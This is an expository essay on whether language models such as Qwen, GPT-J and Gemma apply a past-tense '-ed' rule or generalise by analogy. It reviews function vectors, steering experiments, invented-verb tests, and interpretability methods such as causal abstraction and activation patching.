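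Merullo and colleagues' transfer test goes further, because a vector from one context helped with other verbs. That is hard to explain if each verb has its own entry and shares nothing with the others. But the vector also helped with irregular verbs, so it probably did not stand for "add -ed". As in the example with "walk" and "go", a general instruction to choose the past form can work with a stored list of past forms. Pinker's account instead predicts a difference between regular and irregular verbs, which a test with only regular verbs cannot detect.

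Qwen could also have memorised the past tenses, since all 62 verbs probably appeared in both forms many times in its training data. An invented verb has no past-tense token, so the model would have to produce the stem and then the ending. The experiments on Qwen never required this.

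## The search for a single past-tense rule in language models

The parts that help Qwen and GPT-2 produce past-tense forms are whole attention heads and layers, which also have other functions. The rule Pinker describes would be more compact, a single operation that adds -ed to any stem. If a pretrained model contains this operation as one object, such as a vector or a feature, activating that object should cause past-tense output and removing it should prevent that output. The operation should work on any regular verb, including invented ones.

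### Function vectors

A language model can pick up a task from examples. After a prompt that pairs "walk" with "walked" and "jump" with "jumped", it will probably respond to "play" with "played". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the activations that carry the task from the examples to the answer. They computed a function vector for each of more than 40 tasks, including present to past, as follows:

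1. Run the model on many prompts with correct pairs, and average each attention head's output at the last position.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer indicate the task, and run the model again.
3. During this second run, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Select the heads with the largest effects across all tasks, and add up their average outputs for the task in question.

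effect of a head = p(correct answer, head replaced) − p(correct answer, head unchanged)

function vector = sum of the selected heads' average outputs on the task

In GPT-J, the same 10 heads, selected from 448, supply the function vector for every task, so none of them is specifically a past-tense head. The vectors for "past tense" and "capital city" therefore differ only in what those heads output. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) scores heads in the same way, averaging over 37 tasks.

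To test a vector, Todd and colleagues gave the model a single word without examples and added the vector to the model's activations at the last position, about a third of the way through the layers. GPT-J's average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the much larger Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%.

The past tense had the weakest result of the six tasks. Its vector produced the right answer for 19.7% of verbs, compared with 47.0% for plurals and 83.2% for capital cities. The test included only verbs that the model inflected correctly after ten examples, so the vector carried a small part of what the examples had provided. The choice of heads may be partly responsible, since averaging over all tasks could leave out a head that matters mainly for verbs.

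The past-tense vector must do more than favour past-tense words. When Todd and colleagues used it alone to rank the vocabulary, the top words did include "received", "changed", "killed" and "answered". But when they constructed new vectors to favour the same words, one that matched the top 100 words scored only 4.4%, and one that matched the whole vocabulary scored only 6.8%. The original vector also had much less effect when they added it in late layers, which suggests that later layers have to process it.

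"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" concludes that a function vector triggers a procedure elsewhere in the model rather than performing the task itself. The paper compares the vector to a function reference in a computer program, which is used to call a procedure but does not contain the procedure's code. The procedure in the model could be a rule or a lookup, so finding the vector does not show which one the model uses.

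The instruction does seem to be partly separate from the choice of verb. Todd and colleagues also used tasks in which the model sees a list of words and has to work on the first or the last. They built a vector for the past tense of the last verb out of three others:

past of last = copy last + past of first − copy first

This vector gave the right answer 29% of the time, compared with 18% for a vector taken directly from examples of the task. GPT-J scored 89% with ten examples in the prompt, so the combined vector reproduces some of the model's ability but not most of it.

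### Vectors that work but cannot be read

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, obtained much higher scores for the past tense with a simpler method. He averaged a model's activations on prompts with five examples and subtracted the average on the same prompts without examples:

vector = average with examples − average without examples

He tested this on 90 verbs, eight wordings of the prompt and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models gave the correct past tense 82% to 98% of the time with the vector, compared with 43% to 67% without it.

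These scores are not comparable with the 19.7% from Todd and colleagues, whose vector had to supply the instruction. Most of Nadaf's prompts already named the task, as in "The past tense of walk is", so his vector only had to strengthen it. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 100% on that wording but 68% on "Yesterday I walk, so I", which does not name the task. All of Nadaf's figures are somewhat optimistic because he reported the best result over many layers and strengths.

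When Nadaf tried to read the vectors as words, the 50 top-scoring tokens were mostly fragments such as "deo" and "aber", even for vectors that worked over 90% of the time. The paper's title refers to this result. Todd and colleagues had found recognisable past-tense verbs. The difference may come from Nadaf's subtraction method, which keeps everything that distinguishes a prompt with examples from one without, including the mere presence of examples.

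Nadaf applied early decoding to prompts without the vector and checked whether the correct past-tense form was among the top ten tokens. At the best layer, it was for 63% to 100% of verbs, depending on the model. The past tense therefore does not appear among the ten combinations of task and model in which a vector worked even though early decoding could not find the answer at any layer.

In the version of Llama trained to follow instructions, the vector worked best around layer 14 on average, but the correct past tense became readable only from layer 24. This delay is consistent with the vector encoding what to do and later layers producing the word, as the late feed-forward layers appear to do in Qwen and GPT-2.

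Nadaf's results also weaken the case for a single past-tense vector. Each wording produced its own vector, though a vector from one wording usually worked with another. In the base version of Llama, average accuracy fell only from 89% to 79% when vectors were used with a different wording. Yet across all twelve tasks, the similarity between two vectors barely predicted whether one could replace the other, after accounting for the task. If the rule were one exact direction, vectors closer to it should have worked better.

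### Steering whole sentences

A single past-tense form is a narrow test, because English often marks tense on a word other than the main verb. In "She was driving her car", "was" marks the past tense. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied both tense and *aspect*, the distinction between forms such as "drove", "was driving" and "had driven".

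The researchers calculated a direction for each tense and each aspect from the average activations on labelled sentences, adjusting for how much the activations varied within each category. As two models generated text, they added the chosen direction to the activations at every new token. A steered sentence counted as a success if probes identified the intended tense or aspect when the model reread the sentence without steering. Sentences without a verb or with heavy repetition did not count.

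When the models generated text freely, steering the tense succeeded 94% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 96% of the time in Qwen 2.5 7B. Steering the aspect succeeded 66% and 51% of the time, respectively. Success rates were lower when the prompt contained examples of repeating a sentence or changing its tense or aspect. They ranged from 18% for aspect in both models to 73% for tense in Qwen.

The free sentences are the easier test partly because the model can choose a verb whose past tense it knows. In the other tasks the prompt supplies the verb, but the steering also has to override the pattern in the examples, so the lower scores don't show that the models had trouble inflecting the verb.

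In one layer of Llama, the directions that separated tenses were almost at right angles to those that separated aspects, with a similarity of 0.02. The model can therefore represent tense and aspect largely independently, as English grammar does. The past direction has to cover "drove", "walked" and "was driving", so it represents a time or a grammatical category. An operation that adds -ed would have to come after the model has represented the past in this way.

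### Invented verbs

None of these steering experiments used invented verbs. In the newsletter series *Rule or Rote?*, Blackwell gave five models past-tense sentences with verbs such as "wug", "blick", "dax", "plim" and "gorp", and measured how often the models produced -ed.

| Model | Invented verbs | Familiar verbs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 54% | 100% | 46 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 53% | 96% | 43 |
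| Pythia-2.8B | 62% | 100% | 38 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58% | 98% | 40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76% | 100% | 24 |

The models do more than look up stored pairs, but Blackwell argues that they lack a clean rule, since a rule would treat "wug" exactly like "walk". This is one author's informal experiment, and Blackwell names only five invented verbs, so the exact percentages are weak evidence.

One of his readers raised the more specific problem that "walked" is often a single token, which a model can retrieve whole, while "wug" may reach the model as "w" and "ug". The verbs in the two columns therefore differ in how they are split as well as in whether they are familiar. Blackwell accepts that this may explain some of the gap and suggests testing a model that reads single letters. It would be simpler to compare the invented verbs with rare real verbs that also split into fragments. Spelling may matter too,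 because "wugged" and "plimmed" double a consonant before the ending, and Blackwell does not explain how he scored such forms.

Even a gap that survived these checks would not exclude a rule. Analogy predicts a gap, but a learner who has a rule can also show one by failing to apply the rule when a word is strange or hard to process. Berko's children supplied "melted" far more often than "motted", and adults in the study by Pantelidou and colleagues also fell short of 100% on invented plurals.

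*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, a peer-reviewed 2025 paper by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, uses invented adjectives to better test whether a model uses rules or analogy. The test is whether GPT-J adds -ity or -ness to turn an adjective into a noun. Adjectives in -able nearly always take -ity and those in -ish take -ness, while those in -ive and -ous vary. Hofmann and colleagues fitted a rule-learning program and an analogical program to GPT-J's training data and compared their predictions with GPT-J's choices.

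Both programs predicted GPT-J's preferences about equally well for the regular groups, but the analogical program did much better for the variable groups. GPT-J's preferences also depended on the frequency of individual words, even in the regular groups. Analogy with stored words explains this more easily than a rule does. The study is good evidence that GPT-J uses analogy for these nouns, but it does not show that GPT-J does so for verbs, where one ending covers nearly every new case.

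Ordinary wug tests don't reveal how a model inflects words, because applying a rule and copying similar words give the same answers on a highly regular pattern. The choice of invented words can make the two even harder to distinguish. Pantelidou and colleagues made theirs by changing the first consonant of real words, which produced "bocket", "capkin" and "rospital". A model could form the plural of each by copying the plural of "pocket", "napkin" or "hospital". They also describe an earlier wug test in which ChatGPT-3.5 did better in German than in English, although English has simpler plurals and more training text. Such comparisons show where a model generalises well, but a test of the rule itself would need words like "ploamph", which resemble no real verb.

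### Looking for an "-ed" feature

Blackwell next searched inside the models for a mechanism that turns on the regular ending. In Gemma-2-9B, he found the feature that responded most cleanly to -ed and strengthened it to see whether the model would produce "goed". It did not, and a random change of the same strength produced more such errors. He reports the same outcome in six variations of the experiment, across three model sizes and two methods.

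When Nadaf switched the feature off, the model still wrote past tenses correctly but became slightly worse at understanding them. He concludes that the feature detects the suffix but does not produce it. This is plausible, and may be due to how he chose the feature. A feature that responds to -ed is active once the ending is in the text, but the model has to predict the ending one step earlier. Nadaf cites Arad and colleagues, who found that features that respond to something in the text are rarely the ones that make a model produce it.

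"Goed" is also an awkward test of the rule. In Pinker's account a stored "went" blocks the rule, and a large language model has met "went" very often. In this invented example, a feature adds 3 to the score of the regular form, and the model gives whichever form scores higher:

| Verb | Regular form | Strongest rival | Regular form with feature | Answer with feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go | goed, 5 | went, 12 | 8 | went |
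| wug | wugged, 5 | wug, 7 | 8 | wugged |

The feature does what the rule requires, but someone who tested only "go" and looked only at the answer would find no effect. Measuring the probability of "goed" would reveal the change. Blackwell does not say whether he measured the answer or the probability, but "wug" would have been a better verb to test in either case.

Blackwell's other two searches are no more decisive. A readout trained to tell regular from irregular verbs was right 62% of the time, and he would expect 85% to 95% for a clean category. He gives no baseline, and if 62% of the verbs were regular, always answering "regular" would score the same. More importantly, Pinker's account does not need such a category. In his account, the rule applies whenever no stored form blocks it, so nothing has to mark "walk" as regular.

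He also switched off the model's components one at a time and found none that affected only regular verbs or only irregular verbs. This method can miss a mechanism that has a backup, as it would in Bullinaria and Chater's networks with many spare hidden units.

Nadaf trained probes with a hidden layer to predict a verb's past tense from a model's activations, and tested them on verbs they had not seen. The correct form was among a probe's top ten answers for at most 5.6% of the verbs. Applying the models' own output weights to the same kind of activations put the correct form in the top ten for 63% to 100% of the verbs, so the information was there. The probes probably failed because they had never learned to output the past forms of the new verbs.

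A failed search is stronger evidence against a rule if the search would probably have found the rule had it existed. Researchers could estimate that probability by running the same search on a network built to contain an "-ed" switch. Without such a check, Blackwell's results make it less likely that there is a simple switch at the places he tried, but a rule could still be spread over several components. He also notes that failing to find something does not prove its absence.

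### A direction that produces "goed"

For the third part of the series, Blackwell stopped choosing candidates by hand and used gradient descent, the method that trains networks, to search for the single direction that best made a model output "goed". At the end of the second part, he says the direction worked 100% of the time on words "it had never seen", presumably meaning that it also produced regular forms of other irregular verbs, which the search had not used. He also warns that the story is more complicated.

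Success on unseen words makes it unlikely that the direction merely stores a few answers, and shows that a single intervention can have a general effect. This rules out the strongest interpretation of the earlier failures, that no direction could make a model add -ed to irregular verbs. But the search was designed to find a way to change the model's behaviour, not to explain its normal behaviour. The direction makes the model produce forms such as "goed", which a model that has learned "went" does not normally produce.

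It could do so by activating the process that turns "wug" into "wugged", by suppressing stored irregular forms so that the regular form is the best remaining answer, or by raising the score of the token "ed" after any word. The last possibility would be easy to check with nouns, since a rule for verb stems should not add "ed" to "table" when the sentence calls for a noun.

The optimiser also has a lot of freedom, because a direction in Gemma-2-9B consists of 3,584 numbers and many different directions may have the same effect. Nadaf cites a report of more than 800 almost perpendicular vectors that each made a model write code. Blackwell could measure how much this freedom matters by repeating the search with a made-up past-tense ending such as "-ob". If the optimiser just as easily finds a direction that produces "walkob" and "goob" on unseen verbs, its success with "-ed" is little evidence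 that the model already contained an "-ed" rule.

An optimised direction can even change the model's output through a route that the model never uses on its own. To test for this, researchers could record the model's activations on ordinary sentences with invented verbs and check whether they move along the direction just before -ed appears. If the model does use the direction, removing that movement should stop it from writing "wugged" but leave "went" and the invented verb's other endings intact.

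## When an analysis shows that a network implements a rule

How much an experiment like the search for a "goed" direction can establish depends on what the researchers changed and what they compared the result with. The ten cases differ in both.

| Task | What researchers examined | Kind of evidence | Control | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense, 1986 network | Answers, and the weights of a small version | Correct forms of new verbs | Verbs kept out of training | More than stored pairs, but no particular mechanism |
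| Past tense, eleven soft rules | Weights | New matrices that add up to a working network | No arbitrary verb classes for comparison | Separate rules can do the job, but the original network may not use them |
| Reading aloud | Hidden activations | Directions that separate two vowels | Random groups of words | A direction can separate the vowels without being the one the network uses |
| German plurals | The encoder's state | Probes, then changes to the state | Meaningless labels | The state partly determines the ending |
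| Copying digits, and tense in GPT-OSS | Encodings | Replaced and edited encodings | Combinations left out of the fit | Mostly reusable items in roles, with later steps unknown |
| Tense of whole sentences | Attention heads | Pruning | Networks with random weights | Some heads can support each rule on their own |
| Modular addition | Weights and activations | Fitted formulas and ablation | Removal of other frequencies | The network uses angles, but how it combines them is in dispute |
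| ABA and ABB patterns | Attention heads | Patching and ablation | Low-scoring heads in the same layers | A state for the rule, and a later copying step |
| Past tense in Qwen | Heads and feed-forward layers | Path patching and ablation | Chinese prompts | The choice of verb and its tense are partly separate |
| Search for one "-ed" rule | Vectors and features | Steering | Random changes of equal strength | Vectors can trigger the past tense, but nobody has found a single rule |

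Ablation shows that a network needs a component, but the network also needs many components that have nothing to do with the rule. Patching can be more informative, because a hypothesis about what an activation represents predicts a particular new answer. Damage alone would be unlikely to shift the output toward that answer, as the ABA and ABB experiments illustrate.

Controls that use random labels, random weights or low-scoring attention heads guard against methods that would give a positive result whatever the network had learned. They do not rule out the possibility that the network uses a different algorithm that gives the same answers. To tell two such algorithms apart, researchers need predictions on which they differ, beyond the answers themselves, as they have for the "clock" and "pizza" algorithms for modular addition.

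### Causal abstraction

Pinker and Prince asked whether a network's states correspond to the intermediate states of a program. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, turn this into a formal definition with three parts:

- a *high-level algorithm*, which consists of variables and a formula for calculating each one from others
- an *alignment*, which gives each variable its own group of units in the network and translates their activations into a value of that variable
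- a requirement that matching interventions have matching effects.

The groups cannot overlap, and some units may belong to no group. Networks often spread a variable over many units, so researchers may first rotate the coordinates of the activations and then align variables with directions instead of units. The requirement is:

translation of the network's state after an intervention = state of the algorithm after the translated intervention

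An earlier paper, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third. A researcher runs it on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the activations that seem to hold the first sum with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network will answer 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

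The same test works for a toy past-tense algorithm with one variable, whether the stem's final sound is voiced. The algorithm adds d to the stem if the value is "voiced" and t if it is "voiceless". For now, it covers only regular verbs that do not end in t or d.

| Verb in the main run | Activation taken from | Value of the variable | Predicted ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | walk | voiceless | t |
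| walk | jog | voiced | d |
| jog | walk | voiceless | t |
| jog | jog | voiced | d |

Patching from "jog" into "walk" should therefore produce "walk" with a d sound at the end, which no English speaker says. The stem should stay the same. If the k also turned into a g, the patch would have transferred more than voicing.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* measures how often such predictions hold:

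interchange intervention accuracy = interventions where network and algorithm give the same output / interventions tried

If the researcher patched a place that had no effect, "walk" would keep its t and "jog" would keep its d. Two of the four predictions would still be correct, so an accuracy of 50% here would not be evidence that the network implements the algorithm. If the researcher patched every verb only with its own activations, the measure would be the same as ordinary accuracy.

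Even 100% on these four rows would be consistent with two algorithms. The patched activation might represent voicing, or it might already represent the finished ending. Verbs like "want" can distinguish the two. Suppose the algorithm also checks whether the stem ends in t or d, and adds an extra syllable if it does. Patching only the voicing value from "jog" into "want" should then change nothing, because the stem still ends in t and the output is still "wanted". Patching the finished ending should replace the extra syllable with a plain d.

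According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an algorithm is an exact abstraction of a network if the intervention accuracy is 100%, and an approximate one if it is lower. In practice, researchers test only a sample of interventions, so 100% accuracy shows a match only for the kinds of intervention they tried.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method in 2021 to two networks that judged how two sentences are related, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The task came with a symbolic algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. A network based on BERT got 88% of new examples right, and a recurrent network got 46%. The method showed a partial match between the BERT network's activations and the algorithm's variables but no match for the recurrent network, which a probe alone could not have established.

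### Several algorithms for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether these tests identify a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can calculate XOR as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These two methods use different intermediate variables but always give the same answer.

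Méloux and colleagues studied a network that computes XOR and is small enough to search exhaustively. They tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They also searched for circuits first and interpreted them afterwards. This search found 85 circuits that computed XOR without the rest of the network, and each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates.

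As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. This fits the idea that spare units create some of the ambiguity.

The circuit counts are less troubling than they look, because a circuit that works after researchers remove the rest of the network shows what those parts can do alone, as with the pruned tense networks. The 159 alignments are a more serious problem because they passed interventions on the complete network.

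Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. One is that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer, but it does not establish whether the network implements a particular rule. Another is to choose the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this still left more than one candidate. A stricter reply is that full causal abstraction must account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving any out. High interchange intervention accuracy does not require this.

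*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why many explanations may fit the same network. Researchers may allow too many kinds of explanation, which they can fix by allowing fewer. Or the network may contain several mechanisms that could each produce the answer alone, in which case researchers need more targeted interventions.

The ambiguity matters only if the remaining explanations disagree about the question being asked. If every remaining alignment had a separate state for voicing, a researcher could conclude that the network uses voicing without knowing which alignment was correct. Patching "want" is useful because it tests the one point on which the two past-tense algorithms differ.

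### Maps that make any algorithm fit

An alignment can use a more complicated map than a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers allow any reversible map, they can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it. The proof assumes that each layer preserves enough information to identify the input and has some possible activations that lead to each output. It also assumes that the set of inputs is countable and that the network has enough units in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

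For the past tense, the map could perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. The activations identify the verb, so a complicated map could look up whether that verb ends in a voiced sound. After a swap, it could set the activations to values that make the network produce the required ending, even if the network never used voicing.

Sutter and colleagues also tried this in practice, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's only variable was whether the two names recur in the same order. With a flexible map, its interchange intervention accuracy was 100% even on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with a flexible map, the algorithm fitted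 the model almost perfectly from the start of training.

The general proof does not apply if researchers use only linear maps, such as rotations. In the same model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. But the maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned some of the task. The restriction is justified only if the network stores the variable linearly, and researchers can't prove that with an experiment that relies on assuming it.

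Testing the map on new items is a more direct safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the flexible map on some names and tested it on others, it failed. A researcher could fit the voicing map on some verbs and test it on others, including invented ones, as a wug test of both the map and the network. Repeating the fit on a network with random weights would show how much of the score the map can produce without a trained network.

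This objection applies much more to patching a direction that an optimiser found by searching for a desired output than to patching the outputs of whole attention heads, as the study of the ABA and ABB patterns did. Patching whole outputs involves no fitted map that could supply the answer.

### Patches that open an unused route

Even a linear patch can give misleading results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes an example with three hidden units. The network copies its input x to units 1 and 3, while unit 2 stays at 0. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so it always equals x.

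| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, unit 3 patched from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 along the direction "unit 1 plus unit 2" | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches change the output to 5, but only the first uses the route that normally carries x. In the second, the difference between the two inputs comes from unit 1, which has no effect on the output. The patched direction combines units 1 and 2, so the patch transfers part of that difference to unit 2, which is normally inactive but does affect the output.

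Makelov and colleagues argue that this happens in GPT-2, on a task like the one with Juana and Kristi. They searched for directions that carry the order of the names, then patched those directions. The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in the lead | Answers switched |
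|---|---|---|
| A whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the running vector | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the next components barely read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The most informative result came from replacing all of the layer's activations. If the layer normally carried the order of the names, this should have helped the wrong name, but it slightly favoured the correct one.

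Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the test that removes part of a direction. In the three-unit network, raising unit 3 and lowering unit 2 by half as much leaves the output unchanged, so part of the direction for unit 3 counts as unable to affect the output. After removing that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject unit 3, even though that unit carries x.

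They also note that GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right, and they think a patch that switches 4.2% of the answers has failed to find anything. In their own work on another language model, they report accuracies of around 85%. Makelov and colleagues consider a large change in the lead important even if few answers switch, because several parts of a model often contribute to the same signal. On either view, the direction is poor evidence that this layer normally stores the order of the names.

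When researchers use patching to test whether a network implements a rule, it therefore matters whether the patched state also occurs in normal operation. In the three-unit network, unit 2 is always 0 in normal operation, but the patch sets it to 2. Researchers can look for such unusual values and check that patching the whole component has an effect in the same direction as the original patch.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

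In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks work the same way, even if nobody knows how either one works. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Researchers can't list every network that implements a given algorithm, so they generate a sample. They alter parts of a network that seem irrelevant to the task and treat the result as another implementation of the same algorithm. To compare two networks, they check whether each altered network's activations are more like those of its original or those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. If the two networks share an algorithm, each should be the closer match about half the time. The resulting score, *congruity*, is 1 in that case and 0 if the altered networks are always closer to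 their own originals.

To test the score, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its items. They made 100 transformers for each algorithm. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers alone would hardly have distinguished them.

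They also compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models on the task of choosing between two names. Congruity averaged 0.73 among the GPT-2 models, 0.92 among the Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families, which is consistent with earlier studies that found different circuits.

A similar comparison could help with the past tense if researchers built one network that adds -ed by rule and another that works by analogy, then checked which is more like a trained network. However, the method relies on knowing which parts are irrelevant, and Méloux and colleagues found that many different circuits can pass that kind of test. The method also compares activations linearly, so networks that store the same variables in very different ways might look unrelated.

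### What success would mean

Even if a network passed all these tests, researchers would still disagree about what the results showed, along the lines of Pinker and Prince's distinction between implementation, elimination and revision.

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic. For example, someone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". Systems that combine symbols have this property by design, but Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of the time did not. They thought a network that did would merely implement a symbolic system, so the symbols would still provide the psychological explanation.

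Researchers could support this view by finding separate states for the stem and the ending inside a network. They would have to be able to patch each state independently, and the states would have to work the same way for "walk", "wug" and "ploamph". A network that handled all three words without such states would count against the view, at least for the past tense. Failure on "ploamph" would not count against it, because Fodor and Pylyshyn expected ordinary networks to fail in such ways.

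Networks trained on modular addition may implement an exact algorithm, but nobody could have identified it from their answers alone.

According to Smolensky's limitivism, an exact description of a network refers to its activations and weights, and a symbolic description is only approximate. An interchange intervention accuracy below 100% is consistent with this view, but it may only reflect a poor alignment between the symbolic variables and the network's activations. The failed edits to GPT-OSS may have the same cause.

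Stronger evidence would come from failures that the activations can explain but the symbolic account cannot. For example, the voicing patch might often fail on verbs that resemble irregular ones, and the strength of that resemblance in the activations might predict which patches fail. The rule would then be a useful summary of a process that also responds to similarity. If the failures disappeared when researchers found a better alignment, that would instead suggest that the network implements the rule exactly.

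In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake, McCoy, Pavlick and Webb use the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, and the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses to solve it. They place symbols mainly at the computational level and neural networks at the algorithmic level. On this view, "add -ed to the stem" would describe what a speaker or a network has to achieve, without implying that either manipulates a symbol for the stem.

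Their case rests partly on behaviour that people once took as a sign of symbols. For example, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generates have a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shares. They argue that because networks can behave this way, the same behaviour in people is no longer good evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level. But if the networks themselves contain symbols and variables, their success doesn't show that symbols are unnecessary.

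Griffiths and his co-authors recognise this possibility, and say that today's networks probably lie somewhere between implementing symbolic systems and making symbols unnecessary. A past-tense network that generalised correctly through overlapping similarities, with no reusable state for the stem, would support their division of levels. The attention heads for the ABA and ABB patterns are evidence against a strict version of that division, because they transmit information about which item to repeat largely separately from information about what the item is. This separation is part of how the model reaches its answer, so it belongs to the algorithmic level.
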